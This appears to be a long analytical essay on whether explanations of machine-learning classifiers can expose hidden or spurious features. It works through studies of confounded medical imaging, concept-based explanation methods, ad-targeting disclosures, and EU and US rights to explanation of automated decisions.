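Text has the same difficulty. If a review reads "the soup came late and cold", a high importance for "cold" doesn't show whether the classifier counts it against the food or the service.

### A fracture detector that relied on the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They trained a fracture detector on 17,587 of the images. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.78, which means that if you paired an X-ray showing a fracture with one that didn't, the detector would score the fracture higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

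They then trained similar models to predict 19 other facts from the pixels, and all did better than chance. The models identified the type of scanner with an AUC of 1.00, its manufacturer with 0.98, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79. Fifteen of the 19 facts were associated with fractures. Facts about the hospital's procedures predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

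The fracture detector could therefore have been responding to the scanner or the patient instead of the bone. To find out, Badgeley and colleagues tested the same trained detector on different sets of images. They matched the fracture images first with fracture-free images from similar patients, and then with fracture-free images from similar patients whose X-rays the hospital had also handled in a similar way.

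| What the comparison images matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital's procedures, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With full matching, the detector did no better than guessing (the 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, which many medical datasets record, would not have revealed the problem.

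The preprint of the same title by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) helps explain this failure. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so much of the detail about the bone may have been lost before training began. They ran the same test on Gale and colleagues' detector, which was built on Australian data. That detector first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

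The test requires records of the suspected variables, but no heat map or labels for anything in the image. If the hospital had not recorded the scanner, nobody could have matched on it. The test also does not isolate the variable responsible. Matching on patients' symptoms also equalised the fracture rates among patients imaged on the two most used scanners, so part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanner.

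A hidden cue can also mislead a doctor who uses the score correctly. If the score already reflects a recent fall, a doctor who knows about the fall will count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the detector's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model that learned from both together reached 0.86.

### Can an explanation expose a cue nobody suspects?

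Badgeley and colleagues knew which variables to check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help users who don't already suspect a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it.

The researchers planted the cues themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. In a set of hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds as cues, and included knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to images from other classes changed the prediction to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than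 10% of the time for every cue.

They tested four kinds of heat map and two other methods. One was TCAV, which tests a concept that the user defines with example images. It finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with the concept from images without it, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. The other used influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

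The heat maps did highlight the tag when the researchers gave a flawed model an image that contained it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored from 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag.

To simulate a user who does not know about the cue, the paper compared maps from flawed and normal models on images without the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so the flaw would be hard to see with that method. It was 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. But a user normally has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a difference between maps would not identify the tag as the cause, because the tag is not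 in the image.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones, its scores for the flawed and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV did not reliably detect the blur even when they tested for it.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

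| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3. This suggests some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from using the model.

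*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of method on this task. But a method can produce different explanations for flawed and normal models without a person recognising the flaw, so a better score on such a measure would not show whether users can recognise it.

### Newer models

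The networks in these studies are several generations old. Newer models learn from far larger and more varied collections of images and text, but they still respond to misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cues in models that answer questions about images, starting with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o itself suggested a spurious cue for 1,717 of these errors, and human annotators accepted 194 of the suggestions.

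They then tested the suggested cues with artificial images. For example, to test whether an umbrella led a model to label a sunny scene as rainy, they generated ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. They kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models. Both GPT-4o and the annotators had found the other 70 convincing, so a plausible explanation of an error is not enough to establish its cause.

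Some of the 124 may still be false alarms. Suppose a cue has no effect and a model answers half of the questions correctly. With ten images that contain the cue and ten that don't, the model's accuracy would drop by at least 30 points by chance 13% of the time. If three models err independently, at least one would show such a drop about 35% of the time.

The 15 models in the test included some of the strongest of early 2025. The table gives the accuracy of four of them.

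| Model | Original images with a cue | Generated images with a cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Part of the gap comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. They took the original images from GPT-4o's errors, so we should expect low scores from GPT-4o and from any model that makes similar mistakes. The ordinary questions may also be easier for reasons unrelated to cues.

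A general warning helped GPT-4o somewhat, as it had helped the TCAV users. With a prompt that warned of possible misleading features and asked for a description of them first, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42%, close to the level of guessing. Training one of the smaller models on generated images with cues raised its accuracy on unfamiliar cues from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. These results are about whether models rely on cues and don't show whether an explanation would reveal them.

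*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) examines explanations of CLIP, which links images with text, and of two older image networks. Most explanations contained relevant concepts, but a significant share also included irrelevant ones. CLIP had the highest share of plausible explanations. According to the paper, this ranking may reflect how well its method could read concepts from each network rather than how the networks work.

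### Explaining with an incomplete list of concepts

A concept-based explanation describes the output through labelled concepts, for example "praise for the food raises the predicted rating by one star". Unlike a heat map, it can separate food from service, but its list of concepts may be incomplete. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, and nobody has labelled service, the weight on food will include omitted-variable bias.

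Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, propose a method for this situation. MCCE stands for Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer. It uses the classifier's full input to make up for the missing labels, in four steps:

1. For each review, take the vector of numbers with which a language model represents the whole text. Gao and Chen assume that this vector contains information about every concept, labelled or not.
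2. Remove from the vector everything that the labelled concepts can predict by linear regression. Gao and Chen call the remaining columns pseudo-concepts. They are orthogonal to the labelled concepts, which means that they have no linear relationship with them in the data.
3. Fit the classifier's output as a weighted sum of the labelled concepts and the pseudo-concepts.
4. To estimate the effect of changing a concept in a review, change its label, compute the new weighted sum, and subtract the classifier's actual output for the original review.

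In matrix form, if C holds the labelled concepts and H the vectors, the pseudo-concepts are

Z = (I − P)H, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

The number of pseudo-concepts is up to the user. With three of four concepts labelled, nine or twelve worked best.

### The test on restaurant reviews

To check such estimates, one needs to know what the classifier would have output if only one concept had changed. CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, makes this possible. Human editors took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and rewrote them to change one aspect at a time, for example by turning praise for the food into a complaint. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Annotators labelled food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or unknown. The true effect of an edit is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original.

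Gao and Chen hid the labels of one or two of the four concepts and compared four methods. The simplest finds another review with the desired labels and uses the classifier's output for it. A plain regression, which they call S-Learner, predicts the output from the labelled concepts alone. The causal proxy model is a second language model, trained on pairs of original and edited reviews to predict the classifier's output after an edit. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) also reports that using a variant of this model to remove a concept's influence weakened the link between food and the predicted sentiment by 57.5%.

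The output is five numbers, one for each star rating, so an estimated change in it can be wrong in size or direction. Cosine error measures only direction and is 0 if the direction is exactly right. L2 error is the overall distance between the estimated and true changes. The table gives the results for BERT, a widely used language model; lower is better.

| Method | Cosine, two hidden | Cosine, one hidden | L2, two hidden | L2, one hidden |
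|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another review with the same labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Plain regression | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| Causal proxy model | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| MCCE | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

MCCE is clearly better than the plain regression when two concepts are hidden. Overall, it is about as good as the causal proxy model, which is useful because MCCE doesn't need the edited reviews that the proxy model is trained on. MCCE beats the proxy model only on direction, and only when two concepts are hidden. With one hidden, the proxy model is very slightly ahead.

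Gao and Chen found similar results with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, and larger advantages with Llama 3. The Llama 3 figures may contain a copying error, because the cosine errors of the three rival methods with one concept hidden (0.72, 0.60 and 0.57) are exactly the same as those for RoBERTa. The test used only one dataset, CEBaB. Gao and Chen say they know of no other public dataset with suitable edited texts.

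### Does MCCE correct the bias?

Gao and Chen attribute the improvement over the plain regression to a reduction in the bias from missing concepts. A check that they do not report, using a standard result from regression, suggests a different explanation. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, adding columns to a least-squares regression leaves the existing coefficients unchanged if the new columns are orthogonal to the old ones. Let y be the classifier's outputs, β the weights on the labelled concepts C, and γ the weights on the pseudo-concepts Z. Least squares requires that

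CᵀCβ + CᵀZγ = Cᵀy

Step 2 makes CᵀZ equal to zero, so the weights on the labelled concepts become β = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy, the formula for a regression on those concepts alone. Any omitted-variable bias in those weights remains.

For example, let food c and service s each be 1 when good and −1 when poor, with both values equally common. Suppose they agree in 80% of reviews, so their correlation is 0.6, and the classifier outputs c + 2s. Nobody has labelled service, and a regression on food alone gives a weight of 2.2 instead of 1. Now suppose the language model's vector happens to contain service perfectly. The pseudo-concept is the part of service that food does not predict, s − 0.6c, and the regression finds

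c + 2s = 2.2c + 2(s − 0.6c)

The fit is perfect, but the weight on food is still 2.2. A regression on food and service themselves would have given the correct weights of 1 and 2. But we can't leave out step 2, because the classifier computes its output from a vector of this kind. A regression on the whole vector could therefore reproduce the output without giving the labelled concepts any weight.

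The improvement can come from step 4, which subtracts the classifier's actual output. The plain regression is scored in the same way, so its estimate contains both the bias in the weight and the error in predicting the original review's output. The pseudo-concepts reduce the prediction error. The table shows this for reviews with poor food, where changing the food to good would actually raise the output by 2.

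| Service | Share of these reviews | Actual output | Plain regression's estimate | MCCE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | −3 | 2.2 − (−3) = 5.2 | 1.4 − (−3) = 4.4 |
| Good | 20% | 1 | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | 5.4 − 1 = 4.4 |
| Average error | | | 2.72 | 2.40 |

Both methods give an average estimate of 4.4, more than twice the true effect. MCCE has the smaller error only because its estimates don't vary. If the plain regression subtracted its own prediction for the original review (−2.2) instead of the actual output, it would also estimate 4.4 every time. Scoring it this way on CEBaB would show how much of the improvement comes from a better fit. Some of the difference may also arise because the plain regression in the experiment is logistic, while MCCE uses least squares.

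In Gao and Chen's own results, the fit is good. When they trained MCCE to predict the real star ratings, its macro-F1, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.71 with two concepts hidden, compared with 0.72 for BERT itself.

The calculation above keeps the pseudo-concepts fixed when the food label changes, but the printed formula could also mean recomputing them with the new label. In the example, recomputing would give the correct effect of 2, because the vector contains only service. If the vector instead contained only the classifier's overall score, the recomputed pseudo-concept would cancel the change, and the estimated effect would be 0. A real vector contains a mixture of both, so neither reading guarantees a correct estimate. Under both readings, MCCE's weights, which are meant as a global explanation of the classifier, remain biased.

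Querying the classifier with edited reviews avoids the bias, even if nobody has labelled service, because the hidden feature is held fixed. The results are reliable as long as the edit changes nothing else.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

An explainer can also ask how much of the classifier's performance her concepts account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score:

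completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

The accuracy from the concepts alone is the network's accuracy when its internal activity is replaced with the best reconstruction from the concepts and the rest of the network runs as usual. If a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 80% of the time with the reconstruction, and chance is 50%, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 0.75.

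A low score shows that something is missing from the explainer's list of concepts, but it may not show how much. In one example, the classifier combines several independent yes-or-no concepts by XOR, and a list that lacks just one of them scores 0, the same as an empty list.

A completeness score does not measure how often predictions made from the concepts alone match the classifier's, because it is calculated by comparing both with the true labels. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy. The formula implies that predictions from these concepts alone were right about 88.8% of the time. But the two sets of predictions could differ on as many as 21% of reviews if their mistakes were on different ones.

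A proxy can also get a high completeness score. Suppose a perfectly accurate wolf detector uses only snow, and the explainer has labelled only thick fur, which is present or absent together with snow in 95% of images. If half of the images show wolves, fur alone gives 95% accuracy and a completeness of 0.9, even though the classifier ignores fur. A high completeness score therefore has the same problem as high fidelity.

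### Removing confounding with the class label

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, address a different problem, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the image and the concept labels. For example, an annotator may be more likely to mark a bird's wing as "striped" when the light is strong. A model trained to recognise "striped" would then partly learn to recognise strong light.

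Their solution adapts instrumental variables, a technique from economics. An instrument is a variable related to the thing of interest but not to the confounder. They use the class label, here the species of bird, as the instrument. They first replace each image's concept label with the average for its species. They then train a model to predict these averages from the image, and predict the species from the predicted concepts. If light is unrelated to species, it affects the averages for all species equally, so it no longer distorts the comparison between them.

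In a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled concepts, Bahadori and Heckerman found that the image predicted 112 of the concepts better than the species did. This fits their account, though they note that noise in the labels could have the same effect. They also tested artificial data for which the true concepts were known. More data did not remove the ordinary method's bias, but their method came closer to the true concepts. Given enough data, it recovered them perfectly only when the effects of the confounder and the species were completely separate.

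The method depends on the confounder being unrelated to the class, but the cues that cause the most trouble are related to it. Suppose wolves and huskies have thick fur equally often, but annotators mark "thick fur" in 80% of snowy images and 50% of the others. If half of the images of each animal have snow, the average is 65% for both, and the bias does not affect the comparison. If 90% of wolf images and 10% of husky images have snow, the averages are 77% and 53%, and the corrected concept wrongly indicates that wolves have thick fur more often. The assumption would also fail in the hip-fracture data, where the scanner was associated with fractures.

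The method does not require a complete list of concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman fit whatever the concepts leave unexplained with a separate network. An explainer can use the accuracy this network adds to measure how much is missing from the list, but not to identify the missing concepts.

### Searching for features nobody has named

To find the features she is missing, an explainer needs candidates from outside her own list. Yeh and colleagues get candidates by searching the network's internal activity for directions that together have a high completeness score. In a test with artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five mattered, people who looked at the results identified all five, compared with an average of between 2.75 and 3.9 for rival methods.

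Discovered features still need names. For the film-review classifier, phrases close to one of the four directions often contained words such as "worst" and "awful", and phrases close to another contained "excellent" and "perfect". For a third, the most frequent words were "movies", "like" and "see", which suggest no obvious name. Yeh and colleagues checked the directions by adding matching phrases to the end of reviews. Phrases for the "worst" direction lowered the average positive score from 0.516 to 0.103, while those for the "excellent" direction raised it to 0.678.

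A newer way to find candidate features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the classifier's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. A person can then try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers also trace circuits, which show how internal features contribute to one another and to the output.

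*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses circuits to study seven classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Earlier work had reported a spurious cue for each class, such as graffiti for "freight car". When an image contained the cue, its circuit consistently included a feature for it. Switching that feature off made the model rely less on the cue, with little loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation, because switching a feature off is an intervention. But the researchers already knew which cue to look for, as did the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues had warned.

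*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method that automatically flags features the model relies on for a class but that would rarely appear with that class in unbiased images. It gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". No person has to inspect the images, but the method still needs reliable information about which things normally appear together. Flowers really do appear with hummingbirds, for instance, so whether a model should use them depends on its purpose.

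Some searches need only the network's outputs, whereas circuits require access to its inside. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes one small patch of an image at a time and records how the prediction changes. In tests on ImageNet, networks of the same design relied on spurious cues to very different degrees depending on how they had been trained. A case study applied the method to breast masses. Like a heat map, the method locates the cue but does not identify it.

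Generated images can provide the missing detail because they can vary one property while the rest of the scene stays roughly the same, as in Yang and colleagues' sunny scenes with and without an umbrella. But someone must first suggest the umbrella, and the image generator may change other things too. If it tends to add wet pavements to scenes with umbrellas, the measured effect of the umbrella will include the effect of the pavement. Yang and colleagues had people check that the images matched their descriptions, but a person is unlikely to check for a property that nobody has thought of.

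*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gets its suggestions from captions. It studies models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. A captioning program describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects, people and settings mentioned. The method then compares how often each appears in the top-ranked images and in the whole collection.

For the query "person", the share of images showing Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among the images ranked top by the model AIMv2 than in the full dataset, and the share showing smiling people was 12.3 points higher. In a second dataset of faces, 14 of 15 such differences had the same sign. The features the method found also predicted which images would rank near the top, with an average AUC of 0.93 across four datasets.

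Captions are often wrong, but Parent and colleagues prove that these errors need not matter. Suppose the captioner mentions a smile in 60% of images that have one and in 10% of those that don't. If 40% of all images and 70% of the top-ranked ones show a smile, the captions will mention a smile for 30% of all images and 45% of the top-ranked ones. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 15 but keeps its sign.

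The proof assumes that the captioner is equally accurate for the top-ranked images and the rest. Suppose half of the people smile in both close-ups and other images, and the captioner mentions 80% of smiles in close-ups but only 40% in the others. If half of all images are close-ups and the model ranks only close-ups at the top, captions will mention smiles in 40% of the top images and 30% overall. The model will appear to rank images higher for smiles when it actually ranks them higher for being close-ups. Captions also cannot reveal features they never mention, such as a slight blur or the make of a scanner.

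For methods that work inside the network, the completeness formula can measure how much remains unexplained. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and chance is 50%. If replacing its activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction lowers the accuracy to 85%, the full list of features accounts for 87.5% of the accuracy above chance. If the explainer then keeps only the features she can name and the accuracy falls to 70%, the named features account for half of it. The other half depends on features that she cannot name or that the autoencoder did not capture.

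## Does disclosure by the operator remove the problem?

The operator knows which inputs its program receives, so it could name the features that outsiders try to infer. The lender could tell an applicant that it buys a record about her and what the record contains. But the operator also chooses what to mention, and the recipient may have no way to check the disclosure. In online advertising, researchers can check it by buying an ad, choosing who should see it, and comparing their choice with the explanation the platform gives to the people who see the ad.

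### What Facebook left out

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, studied Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. They wrote a browser extension that collected 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 users, recruited from co-workers and families. They then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at the same users, and 96 of the campaigns reached at least one of them. Because the researchers had set the targeting criteria themselves, they knew what a full explanation of these ads should contain.

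| What the researchers specified | What Facebook told the user |
|---|---|
| Two or three attributes that the user must have | One of the attributes |
| An attribute that the user must not have | Nothing about the exclusion |
| An attribute supplied by Acxiom, a data broker | That the data came from Acxiom, but not the attribute |
| A list of contact details | That the user was on a list, but not which detail matched |
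| No location | That the advertiser might want people in the user's current location |

When Facebook explained why a user saw an ad, it usually named the least informative attribute the advertiser had targeted. In 23 campaigns that targeted two attributes of the same type, it always named the one that more users had. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it would mention only video games. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have the other, a user who is told only the common one learns very little about why she saw the ad when most people did not.

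Andreou and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits an attribute that the advertiser used and the user has. They call it misleading if it suggests a reason that the advertiser never specified, as in the last row of the table. Explanations were misleading in this way in all 65 campaigns that did not specify a location. They do not think Facebook intended to mislead anyone, and suspect that its system filled in the user's location automatically.

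The data brokers' attributes resemble the record the lender bought. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that advertisers could choose in the United States, including income and net worth. A user could learn that a broker had supplied data about her, but not what that data was. Facebook's page listing what it had inferred about each user omitted all of the brokers' data.

The 35 users were not a representative sample, but a single counterexample is enough to show that the explanations were not always complete. Andreou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for how Facebook chose which attribute to name is less conclusive. Their study covers only the advertiser's choices, but whether a person sees an ad also depends on rival bids and Facebook's matching algorithm, neither of which the button explained.

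### When the advertiser chooses almost nothing

Facebook's part in choosing the audience has since grown. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes how its parent company, Meta, removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024 and introduced tools that let a machine-learning system find the audience. The system uses people's past purchases and browsing, and the behaviour of similar users. In 2023 Meta added a section about the user's activity to its explanations.

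Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 ads from 201 participants. They paid special attention to local ads, such as those for events or property in a particular town. For 67% of these, the explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States. Another 17% of the explanations mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned online activity.

A generic explanation may still list everything the advertiser chose. If the advertiser asked only for adults in the United States and the learning system picked out the residents of one town, the explanation is complete by the 2018 definition, even though it omits the step that selected this user. Castleman and Korolova think this is a likely reason for the generic explanations, but they could not confirm it because Meta does not reveal which ads use the new tools.

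They also tested whether users could act on what Meta told them. They asked a random half of the participants to choose "See less" for ads about either parenting or weight control. The table gives the average share of ads on the topic, counting each loosely related ad as half an ad.

| Topic | Group | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
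| Weight control | Chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control | Did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. The data do not quite support this. For both topics, the people who chose "See less" did better than the others, but only 74 people chose it, and the study collected at most 22 ads from each participant. The control may have a modest effect that such a small study could not detect.

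### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm later told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. A court in Vienna saw that this was inconsistent with the refusal, and asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to explain.

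The Vienna court's expert had proposed a demanding standard, under which the firm would give CK the data it had used about her, the value it assigned to each factor and the mathematical formula. The firm would also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), required less. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that it may be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If her real assessment differed from the score she received, the firm must explain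 the difference.

The firm also can't withhold everything from CK by citing a trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it CK may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this.

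Telling CK how changes in her data would affect the result can still mislead her if the explanation leaves out how the inputs change together. The earlier applicant, for example, would lose points by moving to a cheaper area because her record would change with her address. Unlike an outside explainer, the lender knows about the record and could warn her.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. A person seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human took part in it. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

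*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed parts of the Act in July 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it should already be in force. But the duties for high-risk systems such as credit assessment start only on 2 December 2027, and the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A lender could argue that Article 86 has no effect on credit decisions until then. An applicant could answer that the Act already lists credit assessment as a high-risk use and that the EU chose not to postpone Article 86.

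### What US law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that her score was too low. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The commentary also allows the lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how or why it counted against her. But a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so if the bought record was one, the notice has to reflect that.

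A notice that lists only the main reasons can leave much of the score unexplained. An applicant might lose 6, 5, 4 and 4 points on four features and 3 points on each of six others. A notice with the four largest reasons would account for 19 of the 37 points she lost. If she was 10 points short of approval, the notice would be useful to her, because fixing the first two problems would get her approved. But someone trying to explain the classifier would still be missing six of the ten features, and the bought record may be one of them.

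| Law | All features? | Main features? | Procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court interprets it | The personal data used, subject to trade secrets | Yes | Yes, in plain terms |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The main elements of the decision | Only the AI system's role |
| US credit law | No | Yes, the principal reasons | No |

### The Rodríguez case

Even a complete list of inputs may not help someone who doesn't know the rule. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after COMPAS used incorrect information to calculate his risk score. As Rudin and colleagues recount, he noticed the error on his form only after the refusal. He could point to the wrong entry but could not show that it had affected his score, so he could not change the decision.

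Suppose a prisoner has a raw score of 0.10, and any raw score above 0 counts as high risk. If one wrong answer added 0.05, correcting it would lower his score to 0.05, which is still high risk. If it added 0.20, correcting it would lower his score to −0.10 and move him out of the high-risk group. To tell whether the error changed his risk group, he needs to know both the answer's weight and the boundary between the groups.

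Someone with access to the program could also have settled the matter by rerunning it with the corrected answer, without revealing the formula. The Court of Justice suggested that this kind of information might be enough for CK, though the prisoner would have to trust whoever ran the program.

Knowing the rule without the inputs doesn't solve the problem either. If the lender published the formula x + 2z but an applicant could not see her own record, she could not work out her score or spot a mistake in the record.

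### The case for models simple enough to publish

Rudin and colleagues conclude more broadly from such cases that courts should replace secret scores with models simple enough for anyone to read and check. People could then argue about whether a rule is fair without first having to guess what it is. Rudin and colleagues also regard the ability to check a decision as a kind of fairness in itself, whatever the error rates for different groups. A published model would solve the problem of hidden features for anyone who also has the person's data.

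A simpler rule also gives a clerk fewer places to make a mistake. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent, about 75% of 137-item forms would contain at least one error, and 40% would contain more than one. Rudin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they suggest that a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every questionnaire with more than 100 items. Only errors in the 28 inputs that COMPAS uses for the score would affect it, and about 25% of people would have at least one. With a rule that used only three inputs, the figure would be 3%.

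Disclosing a scoring rule does not prevent errors in its inputs. In California, someone entered a defendant's long criminal history incorrectly into a much simpler scoring system. The defendant was released and killed a bystander before his trial. A public rule makes it easier to discover a wrong score, but someone still has to check the inputs.

Rudin and colleagues cite studies of several datasets, including the one from Broward County, in which simple models predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones did. The simple models use age and counts of past crimes, and a judge could memorise some of them. These studies are good evidence against needing a secret formula for that task, even though defenders of secret scores may argue that simple models are less accurate. They don't establish that a short rule could detect fractures in X-rays, where the input is thousands of pixels rather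 than a few columns of a criminal record.

Another reply is that companies will not invest in models that anyone can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept that COMPAS took years of painstaking work and that its developer could reasonably expect protection, but they argue that courts don't need this incentive because academics are willing to develop good models at no cost to the justice system. This argument is less convincing for lenders, because a lender competes partly by judging risk better than others do, and university researchers may not have its repayment data.

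People might also game a published rule by changing what it measures without changing the risk. How serious this is depends on the features. Nobody can change their age, and Rudin and colleagues note that criminal records are harder to manipulate than questionnaire answers, which rely on people telling the truth. A published rule based on age and past crimes would therefore be hard to game. A lender's published penalty for having many credit cards would be easier to game, because applicants could close their cards shortly before applying without becoming more likely to repay.

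### What auditors could add

An outsider who can only submit queries cannot certify that an operator's explanation is true. Popoola and Sheppard's argument that such access cannot certify a model's fairness applies here too. The Vienna court warned that CK's right to an explanation would be useless if a firm could give her incorrect information and she had no means of checking it. The court could see a conflict in her case only because her score did not match the refusal. If the firm had sent her a low score with the same account of equal weighting, the court would have seen no conflict.

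The Court of Justice did not require the firm to give CK everything she would need to check its explanation. But an authority or court that receives the protected information can do some of this checking for her. The GDPR also gives data protection authorities power to obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. An authority could compare the firm's explanation with the program and find any input the firm had failed to mention.

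*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. It distinguishes access to the system's internal workings, such as its weights, from access to information about how its developers built and use it, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. It also discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors see this material without leaking it.

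For hidden features, the documentation may be more useful than the weights. Suppose the lender's program computes x + 2z, and the code calls z "input 17". From the code alone, an auditor learns that the input exists and has a weight of 2, which she could not have learned from any fixed query. She needs a description of the data to learn that input 17 is a rating bought from a broker. Similarly, in the hip-fracture study, the hospital's records, not the network's weights, identified the scanner.

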